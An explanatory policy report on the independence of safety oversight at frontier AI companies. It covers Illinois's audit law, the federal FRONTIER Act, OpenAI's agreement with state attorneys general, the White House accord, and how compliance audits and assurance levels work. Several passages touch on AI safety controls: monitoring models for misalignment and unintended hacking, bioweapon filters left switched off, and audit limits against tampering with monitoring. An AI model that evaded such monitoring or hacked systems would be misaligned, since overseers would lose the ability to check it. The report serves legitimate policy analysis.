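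An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that condition by having hired the right specialists. The act doesn't create a licence for auditors, and it requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although few exist for this kind of work. Because qualified auditors are scarce, MultiState counts the wait until 2028 as roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

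Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act covers access to materials but does not mention access to staff, so an auditor could read the minutes of a launch meeting but would have no express right to ask the head of testing what happened there. Companies may well allow interviews anyway, because a refusal would look bad in the final report.

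The auditor then writes a signed report, which must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 and describe and explain any material deviations. The word "substantially" leaves room for judgment. Anthropic's late tests would probably not prevent a finding of substantial compliance, though the auditor might still list them. A launch without the required tests would be harder to excuse. The report also covers the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

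Section 10(d)(2)(C) matters most for the independence of safety staff. It requires the auditor to provide a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The auditor must therefore do more than compare the company's promises with its records. A good auditor could ask many of the questions in section one's table, such as whether the person in charge has ever delayed a launch, and could report in writing if safety staff have no real power.

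The clause has two weaknesses. Nothing else in the act requires a company to designate anyone, and the act sets no minimum standard for internal controls. SB 1047 required companies to designate someone, but Illinois has kept the auditor's assessment without that requirement. An auditor who finds that nobody is in charge can call this a poor control, but the company hasn't broken the law unless its framework promised to appoint someone.

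Empowering a safety officer is also different from separating that role from other duties. An auditor might rightly conclude that Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic chose as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, had substantial power. But some of it came from his senior scientific post, an overlap that the EU Code's arrangement is meant to prevent. The Illinois clause favors a company that puts a senior person in charge, even if that person also wants the model to launch. A careful auditor could point out the conflict, but the clause does not require auditors to do so.

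### Who gets to read the audit

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The company chooses the redactions, but may make only those necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the type of redaction and the reason for it. A finding that the safety officer can't delay a launch would be hard to present as a trade secret, so the public has a reasonable chance of reading it.

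State officials don't automatically see more than the public does. The company sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and if they ask for access, the act still lets the company redact material. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. The attorney general might obtain that copy in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to bring one.

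An unfavorable audit report doesn't stop a launch or require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can seek a fine if the auditor finds that the company broke its framework, but the main consequence is publicity if the auditor finds that the company followed a weak framework and gave its safety officer little power.

### Arguments over the audit

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that the law covers. Both supported the bill, and they had good reason to, because they already publish frameworks and work with outside testers, while a legal requirement also applies to competitors that do neither. The audit clause also gives them considerable control over who audits them and how. Their support suggests that they don't expect the audit to interfere much with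 launches, though it doesn't show that the audit is ineffective.

Governor Pritzker's office called the Illinois law the strongest AI accountability framework in the country, MeriTalk SLG reports. This is fair compared with the laws in California and New York. Those states can punish a company for ignoring its safety framework, but they rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the company's own statements to discover violations. An auditor who checks every year, as Illinois requires, might find a violation that hasn't yet hurt anybody.

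Critics of state regulation object that companies will have to follow different rules in different states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The objection is weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws in general, because the three use nearly the same definitions and a company can write one framework for all of them. It would be stronger if several states required separate audits under different standards.

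There is also a case against requiring audits so soon. If there are no agreed standards and few experienced auditors, companies may pay for a document that looks rigorous but proves little. Worse, a clean report could reassure people who would otherwise keep asking questions. California's abandoned plan to wait until 2030 would have left more time to develop standards. But auditors may not gain much experience until companies are required to hire them, and models are improving so quickly that waiting four years would be risky.

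### When federal rules can replace Illinois's

Illinois's law lets developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's own. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that is equivalent. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal rules, the state treats compliance with them as compliance with its own act. If the developer then breaks the federal rules, it also breaks Illinois law.

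Federal rules can replace Illinois's only if they require incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent third-party audits. The audit condition prevents a company from avoiding the state's audit by following a federal rule that only requires disclosure. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would therefore not easily qualify. New York's clause is narrower and lets federal rules replace only its incident reports.

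Illinois's clause protects the audit only while states remain free to make their own rules. Congress could remove that freedom altogether.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill that draws on the broader Great American AI Act. The bill would override much of what the states have done, but its rules on outside review are stricter than theirs.

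The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but defines company size differently. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Unlike the state laws, this definition would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

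Under the federal bill, large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance, in wording similar to the state laws'. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks, including requirements on governance. The bill lets the Under Secretary decide how strict those requirements are. The Under Secretary could, for example, require a risk officer who doesn't run research, without another vote in Congress. An official who disliked regulation could instead set a minimum that every company already meets.

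#### Two kinds of outside review

The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The clause is nearly identical to Illinois's, including the assessment of how the company designates and empowers senior staff. It improves on Illinois's by giving auditors access to "personnel, systems" and records as well as materials, so they could interview the safety team. But the audit would cover only compliance with the framework, whereas Illinois's auditor also checks transparency reports and compliance with the ban on false statements. Federal officials would receive the redacted audit, although the bill's general rule on redactions also requires developers to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of what they publish.

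Very large developers would also need ongoing adequacy reviews from a licensed "independent verification organization", which California bills have also proposed. The Under Secretary would license these verifiers only if they were independent of the AI industry. Unlike any state auditor, they would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models it used only internally. A verifier could therefore conclude that the head of safety should not report to the head of research, even if the company's framework allowed it.

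The verifier would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the company's response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted copy and send the Under Secretary its response, with the verifier's opinion.

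Deciding what counts as adequate would be harder. Under the bill, a company has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh cheaper software or faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. A verifier would find it even harder to show that a different reporting line would change the balance, so a cautious one might avoid firm conclusions about governance.

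The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. They could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. But they would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The company would choose its verifier and presumably pay for the work. The requirement would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed a verifier that could take on a client, so a shortage of verifiers could delay it indefinitely.

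A company could reject most recommendations without an automatic penalty, although the Under Secretary could write rules that made some corrections compulsory. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An initial order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The company's own safety staff would still have no veto, but a verifier who agreed with them could take the matter to the Secretary, who could suspend the model.

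#### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reporting. A June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about dangerous AI. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has no end date. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

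The bill would probably end Illinois's audit requirement, because it would stop states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about laws that states have already passed. State attorneys general could sign up to receive federal reports and sue under the federal act. Fines would rise to up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

Safety staff could end up with less protection. The bill has no section on whistleblowers and doesn't require an internal channel for complaints. The protections in California and Illinois might survive, because they don't clearly fall into any of the three areas that the bill reserves for federal law. But they partly depend on state-law duties that the bill would remove. An employee who reported that the company had ignored its framework might no longer be reporting a violation of state law, and would then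 have to show a specific and substantial danger.

The federal ban on false statements would also be narrower, covering only statements in a model's transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. An executive could mislead the public in an interview about the safety team's role without breaching it, though other laws might still apply.

The FRONTIER Act looks stalled for now. It went to two House committees when it was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Later that month, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was still debating AI regulation, with no vote expected soon. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*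 (2026). Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

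## What have companies accepted by agreement with officials?

With the FRONTIER Act stalled, the most detailed American rules on how a frontier developer organises its safety oversight come from an agreement that covers only one company. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure on condition that it kept a safety committee that sat outside its for-profit company and could stop a launch. Eleven months later, six companies promised the White House that they would set up safety teams and hire outside auditors. These promises cover more of the industry, but officials cannot enforce them.

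### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. State attorneys general supervise charities and protect their assets, so OpenAI could not easily restructure over their objections. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a typical public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, an entirely separate nonprofit would do philanthropic work under the plan, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

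Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization. After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new company. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The two officials then negotiated further conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed, sets out California's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's.

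### A committee that can stop a launch

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can order measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework would allow the release. Neither the EU Code nor the state laws expressly give anyone inside a company a power like this.

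The California agreement also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general, but the agreement doesn't require it to publish the text.

The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but is barred from the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was chair at the time of the restructuring. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever information the company's directors receive, including any additional safety information. If executives keep a worrying test result from the company's board, the chair has no express right to see it either, although the committee's general authority to review safety practices might let him ask for it.

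The rule that keeps the chair off the company's board doesn't apply to the committee's other members. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one more nonprofit director served only on the nonprofit's board, but the rest may serve on both boards. A committee member could therefore be a director of the company while also deciding whether to stop its next product. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

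To limit the influence of money, another condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The same rule covers the committee's decisions. But the agreement doesn't define a safety issue, so executives could treat a launch date as a commercial matter even if moving it would give testers another month. The nonprofit also has a large financial interest of its own, having received about 26% of OpenAI, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its endowment grows when the company does well, which often depends on launches going ahead.

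The committee already had its main power before OpenAI reached agreement with the attorneys general. In the words of the California agreement, it "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and its wider remit comes from a board resolution of September 2024. Under the agreement, OpenAI gave up the freedom to weaken the committee quietly or to move it into the for-profit company.

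Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about any unused power to stop. Outsiders will find it hard to apply their test to OpenAI, because the California agreement doesn't specifically require the committee to report when it delays a model or demands changes. They may not be able to tell whether a launch slipped because the committee objected or because the engineers needed more time.

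### How the attorneys general keep watch

OpenAI must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to changes such as giving up control of the company or altering its mission. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine those changes. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year.

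Most of these terms protect the nonprofit's control, and far fewer concern particular safety decisions. The agreement doesn't require the Safety and Security Committee itself to meet the attorney general, and the office's right to charge for experts doesn't cover reviewing a launch. The office could raise a launch at a quarterly meeting, but it would first need to know there was a reason to ask.

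If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines. Only California's attorney general and OpenAI are parties, so an employee who saw the company ignore the committee would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act. The parties can end the agreement at any time, but only together. Not For Private Gain notes that Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

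OpenAI's troubles in 2026 show that much can go wrong below the level of the committee. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of models went unheeded for months before the attack on Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. Halting releases wouldn't have prevented the attack, because it began in a test environment. The committee also oversees development, so it could have ordered tighter security for the tests if the warnings had reached it, but the California agreement gives staff no direct route to the committee.

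The agreement also does not protect the reporting lines below the committee. OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 did not change the committee's formal powers, but the people who prepare much of its evidence began reporting to an executive who was also responsible for research.

### Four layers for six companies

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the government's later statement lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish safety frameworks, did not sign.

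*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the two-page accord, which calls for four layers of controls and audits. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

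This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor doing much of what internal audit would do. Part of it is also new for some of the companies, since OpenAI was the only one of the six that did well on board risk committees in the 2025 grading of safety frameworks.

But the accord does little to make a company's internal team independent. The passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* require the auditor and the board committee to be "independent", but require companies only to "empower" the internal team. A company could put that team under its head of research and still keep its promise. The accord also gives the team no express power to delay a launch.

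The auditor's task has a similar limit. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could confirm that a filter blocks every request on the company's list without asking whether the list is long enough. That would make the work a narrow compliance review, because it would cover technical controls and might never cover how executives decide on a launch.

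### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was supposed to follow up on it and adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force began by telling companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

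On 3 December the task force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whom the team answers to; whether an existing team counts |
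| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's criteria and access; when the work must end; who may read the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls the roadmap must cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" convene an independent committee of directors, who will check compliance | What evidence the committee must see; what happens if it finds a failure |

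Oddly, this schedule requires companies to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the auditor to check against. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has finished or even properly started, in which case the directors would have to rely on what the company's own staff tell them.

Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor. A company in a hurry will be tempted to hire a firm it already works with, and the accord doesn't rule out a firm that helped design the controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives this as an example of a conflict that deserves scrutiny. She points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules,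 but the gaps she describes are easy to confirm from the accord's quoted wording.

A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an evaluator to test one model and report privately to the board. Illinois will at least require a signed report that the public can read in redacted form.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Duball found no announced way to enforce it, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it "nonbinding". Trump describes the accord as "morally binding".

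California law could make some of the accord's promises indirectly enforceable. If a company writes the outside audit into its published safety framework, the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the accord's promises out of its framework. It might also breach the state's ban on misleading statements if it falsely told the public that an independent auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk.

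### What the officials could withhold

The two agreements differ in almost every way that affects independence.

| | OpenAI's conditions | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Name a committee and its first chair; set out the chair's access and the power to halt a release | Describes four layers; leaves their powers, membership and standards to each company |
| Enforceability | California can go to court; neither side can withdraw alone | No penalty |
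| Who can check | Attorneys general, through notices; California also through regular meetings | A board committee and an auditor that the company chooses |
| What the public can read | The California agreement and a yearly report on the mission | The accord and the list of deadlines |

OpenAI accepted stricter terms because it needed the attorneys general to agree not to object to its restructuring. Without that agreement, it risked a legal fight over the whole plan. The six companies didn't need to sign the accord to get any comparable approval, so they had less reason to accept court enforcement or a duty to publish. The OpenAI agreement is hard to copy because Google, Meta and Nvidia aren't controlled by a charity, so no attorney general can use charity law to give them a safety committee. Even with OpenAI, the officials had the most bargaining power before the restructuring went through.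 They can now enforce the terms they obtained, but they would find it harder to get more.

### The case for voluntary terms, and against

Voluntary terms take effect quickly. If the companies meet the December deadline, all six will have an outside auditor about three months after signing the accord and a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. Congress has nothing comparable to offer. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. A detailed statute could become outdated in the same way.

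Companies can also change voluntary standards as they learn what works. The six have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and under the accord its measures could still be turned into law later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". The vice-president said that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considered the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

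Critics think companies will keep such promises only while it suits them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Competition is a particular problem for voluntary audits because a company that hires a demanding auditor may have to delay a model, while a rival with a lenient auditor launches on time and has kept the same promise. A safety officer who asks for the stricter auditor will have to justify that disadvantage to the chief executive.

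Speed is a convincing reason to hire auditors before Congress acts, but a much weaker reason to leave the terms of their work private. The companies could have promised to publish each auditor's name, scope and main findings without delaying anything. As things stand, the public may learn in January that all six companies have an auditor without learning what any of those auditors could see.

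## How does an outside review of a company's own process work?

The fact that a company has an auditor tells readers little unless they also know what the auditor chose to read, whom they questioned and what they compared the answers with. Homewood and colleagues set out these choices for a compliance review. They wrote for companies that commission reviews voluntarily, but an auditor working under Illinois's law would face most of the same choices.

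An outside review is expected to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Staff also sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management. A review can also reassure competitors, which matters because some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what rivals have already released. A company that suspects a rival of cutting corners may feel freer to do the same.

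### Turning a promise into a test

The framework of a hypothetical company includes the promise "no launch before the safety team signs off". Before anyone can test whether the company kept this promise, somebody has to decide what it means. A launch might or might not include giving the model to the company's own staff, and "the safety team" could mean its head or any member.

A reviewer could grade the promise as written. This is cheap and outsiders can easily follow the result, but the grade depends heavily on how the reviewer interprets the wording. Homewood and colleagues prefer a control framework for more ambitious reviews. The company first states an objective, the outcome that must hold for it to have kept its promise, and then lists the controls (policies, processes or technical measures) that bring it about. In the illustration, the controls might be a list of people allowed to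 sign, a release system that blocks publication until one of them has signed, and a rule that the signatory gets the full test results five working days in advance.

A third method is to grade each process on a five-level maturity scale, from improvised to fully optimised. Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs, because compliance requires only one target level.

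The company, or a firm it hires, usually writes the controls before the review starts. This gives the company a chance to make them weaker than what its framework promises. If the controls leave out the framework's five-day rule, the reviewer may test only whether a signature exists. A careful reviewer therefore compares the list of controls with the framework before testing any of them.

### Choosing the evidence

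Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. Reviewers gather operational evidence by interviewing staff, reading message threads, sitting in on meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical evidence comes from test results, system logs and the reviewers' own tests.

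In the sign-off example, the organisation chart would show who was supposed to approve a launch, and an email would show who did. The release system's log would show whether the model had already been released before the approval. Only an interview is likely to reveal that the person who signed off had asked for another week and been refused.

But staff may not talk freely. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and a launch that raises the value of everybody's shares is such a reward. Reviewers can reduce the problem with private interviews and anonymous surveys, and the company can tell staff exactly what they are allowed to disclose.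 A survey can't establish who skipped a sign-off, but it can show the reviewer what to investigate, for example if many testers report pressure to approve models.

### Did the control operate?

A reviewer can confirm that a control exists by looking at it once, but needs records from the whole period under review to find out whether it operated. Those records may have the same fault as the control.

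Anthropic's filters are supposed to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. A reviewer who searched the logs for dangerous conversations would have found none from these platforms, and might have concluded that none had taken place.

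Anthropic later had one of its models screen every message sent on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company now considered other such gaps more likely. Its previous risk report had not covered the contractor platforms, so a reviewer who relied on that report to choose which systems to examine would have missed them too.

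A reviewer should start from the activity and then check whether the control was applied. In the sign-off example, the reviewer should first get a complete list of released models, and then look for a sign-off for each one. A reviewer who starts with the folder of sign-offs will miss any model released without one.

#### How many cases to check

Suppose that staff skipped 10% of the required sign-offs. Each randomly chosen case then has a 90% chance of being in order, and the chance that *n* cases are all in order is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of finding at least one skip is:

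1 − 0.9^*n*

If staff skipped 10% of sign-offs, a reviewer who checked 25 randomly chosen cases would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one skipped sign-off, compared with about 47% for six cases. Rarer failures are much harder to catch. If staff skipped only 1% of sign-offs, checking 25 cases would reveal one about 22% of the time, and the reviewer would need 299 cases for a 95% chance. Even one skipped sign-off in a hundred would be serious if it was for the most dangerous model.

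At one major release every 110 days, there are only three or four a year, so a reviewer can examine them all. Sampling is useful for controls that operate constantly, such as approvals for access to a model's weights. The formula and the 93% figure are valid only if the reviewer, not the company, draws the 25 cases at random from a complete list.

### Grading, answering and fixing

The reviewer then grades the findings as pass or fail, or on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and noncompliant. A simple count of departures from the process can mislead, because a missing signature on a minor update matters less than one on a new flagship model.

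Reviewers also have to use judgment when a rule is unclear. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some of the test tasks named in its policy. Under one reading, the policy required it to change the text first. Anthropic counted this among its shortfalls, judged that the new tests were better and clarified the rule. An outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusions, but the company would not have been assessing itself.

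Before the reviewer finishes, the company should be able to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record, so readers can judge whether the auditor had a good reason to soften a finding. They would send unresolved disputes to a process such as arbitration. They think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do.

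The company decides how to respond to a bad result. It can carry on as before, or it can delay some launches or training until it has fixed either the most important problems or all of them. Homewood and colleagues recommend three increasingly ambitious review designs, none of which has the company delay until it has fixed every problem.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
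| Evidence | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result; governments, customers and industry bodies get a summary | The public gets a summary; the others get detailed results |
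| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They consider the first two designs feasible for a leading company's first review. The minimalist design would probably miss a skipped sign-off unless it appeared in the board minutes. It would be almost useless for judging whether safety staff are independent, because the reviewer would see the official structure and talk to few people below the executives who designed it.

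The consequences are weaker than they look in the table. A company can define in advance which areas are important enough to delay a launch, which is sensible, but Homewood and colleagues also let it decide which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with. They admit that a company eager to launch may rush its fixes.

### What a clean result can hide

Suppose the reviewer in the illustration examines all four of the year's launches and finds a signature dated before each one, so the company has kept its promise. But in one case the tester received the results at six in the evening and signed at eleven, after two calls from the head of product. The timestamps and the tester's account could reveal this, but unless the company promised enough time or freedom from pressure in its framework, the reviewer can't grade it as a departure. They can only describe it in their report, and a reviewer with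 a narrow contract may not do that either.

Vague promises cause a different problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave only half marks to OpenAI's commitment that outside experts' opinions will inform its Safety Advisory Group "if provided", which the company can meet without consulting any experts. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies instead state what will trigger a consultation. Until they do, reviewers may have to report that they can't tell whether a company complied.

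Companies can also change the framework before a review begins. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a reviewer covering that whole year would need to apply at least six, including the one in force in January. Some changes directly affect the review's result. Until July, Anthropic had to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but it now has to show them to at least 200 employees. Showing a report to exactly 200 employees would meet the current requirement, though it could have breached the earlier one.

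Larger policy changes can remove the promise that a reviewer would most want to test. GovAI notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The Next Web reports that in May Anthropic also changed its threshold for help with novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous people to models that could "functionally substitute" for rare experts. By August, Anthropic thought its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

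Companies have good reasons to revise a framework as models change, and Anthropic publicly logs its revisions. But a compliance reviewer has to apply the rule in force at the time. At most, the reviewer can list the changes and say whether the company's conduct would have complied with the earlier wording.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Their audits are broader than a compliance review because the auditor also compares the company's practices with regulations and industry standards. Their cost figures are rough guesses.

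| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, through a programming interface; organisation chart; written statements; interviews with key staff | There were no glaring problems in the system examined | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
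| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the workings of key systems; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | The company followed its release procedure for this launch | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside the models; any decision or process; all relevant staff | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
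| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several independent audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both. AAL-4 is for situations in which trusting the company would be too risky, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

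The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for assessing the independence of safety staff. An AAL-1 auditor can ask who reports to whom, but largely accepts the company's answers without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor reads the records of launch decisions and of concerns that staff raised with management, then asks people in different departments how those decisions were really made. An auditor would need at least this much access to discover that a safety team approves whatever it receives. An AAL-3 auditor could follow a dispute over a launch as it happened.

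Even an AAL-2 audit can miss a lot, because the auditor assumes that the areas they sample are typical of the rest, and Anthropic's contractor platforms were not typical.

The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors could meet the deadlines Stan lists with an audit at any of these levels, or even one below the lowest. At the prices above, an AAL-2 audit would be a small expense for any of the six, so price is a weak reason to choose a lower level. Staff time and secrecy are more serious objections.

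### Secrecy and redaction

To judge a frontier developer, a reviewer has to see information that a thief or a rival would want. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

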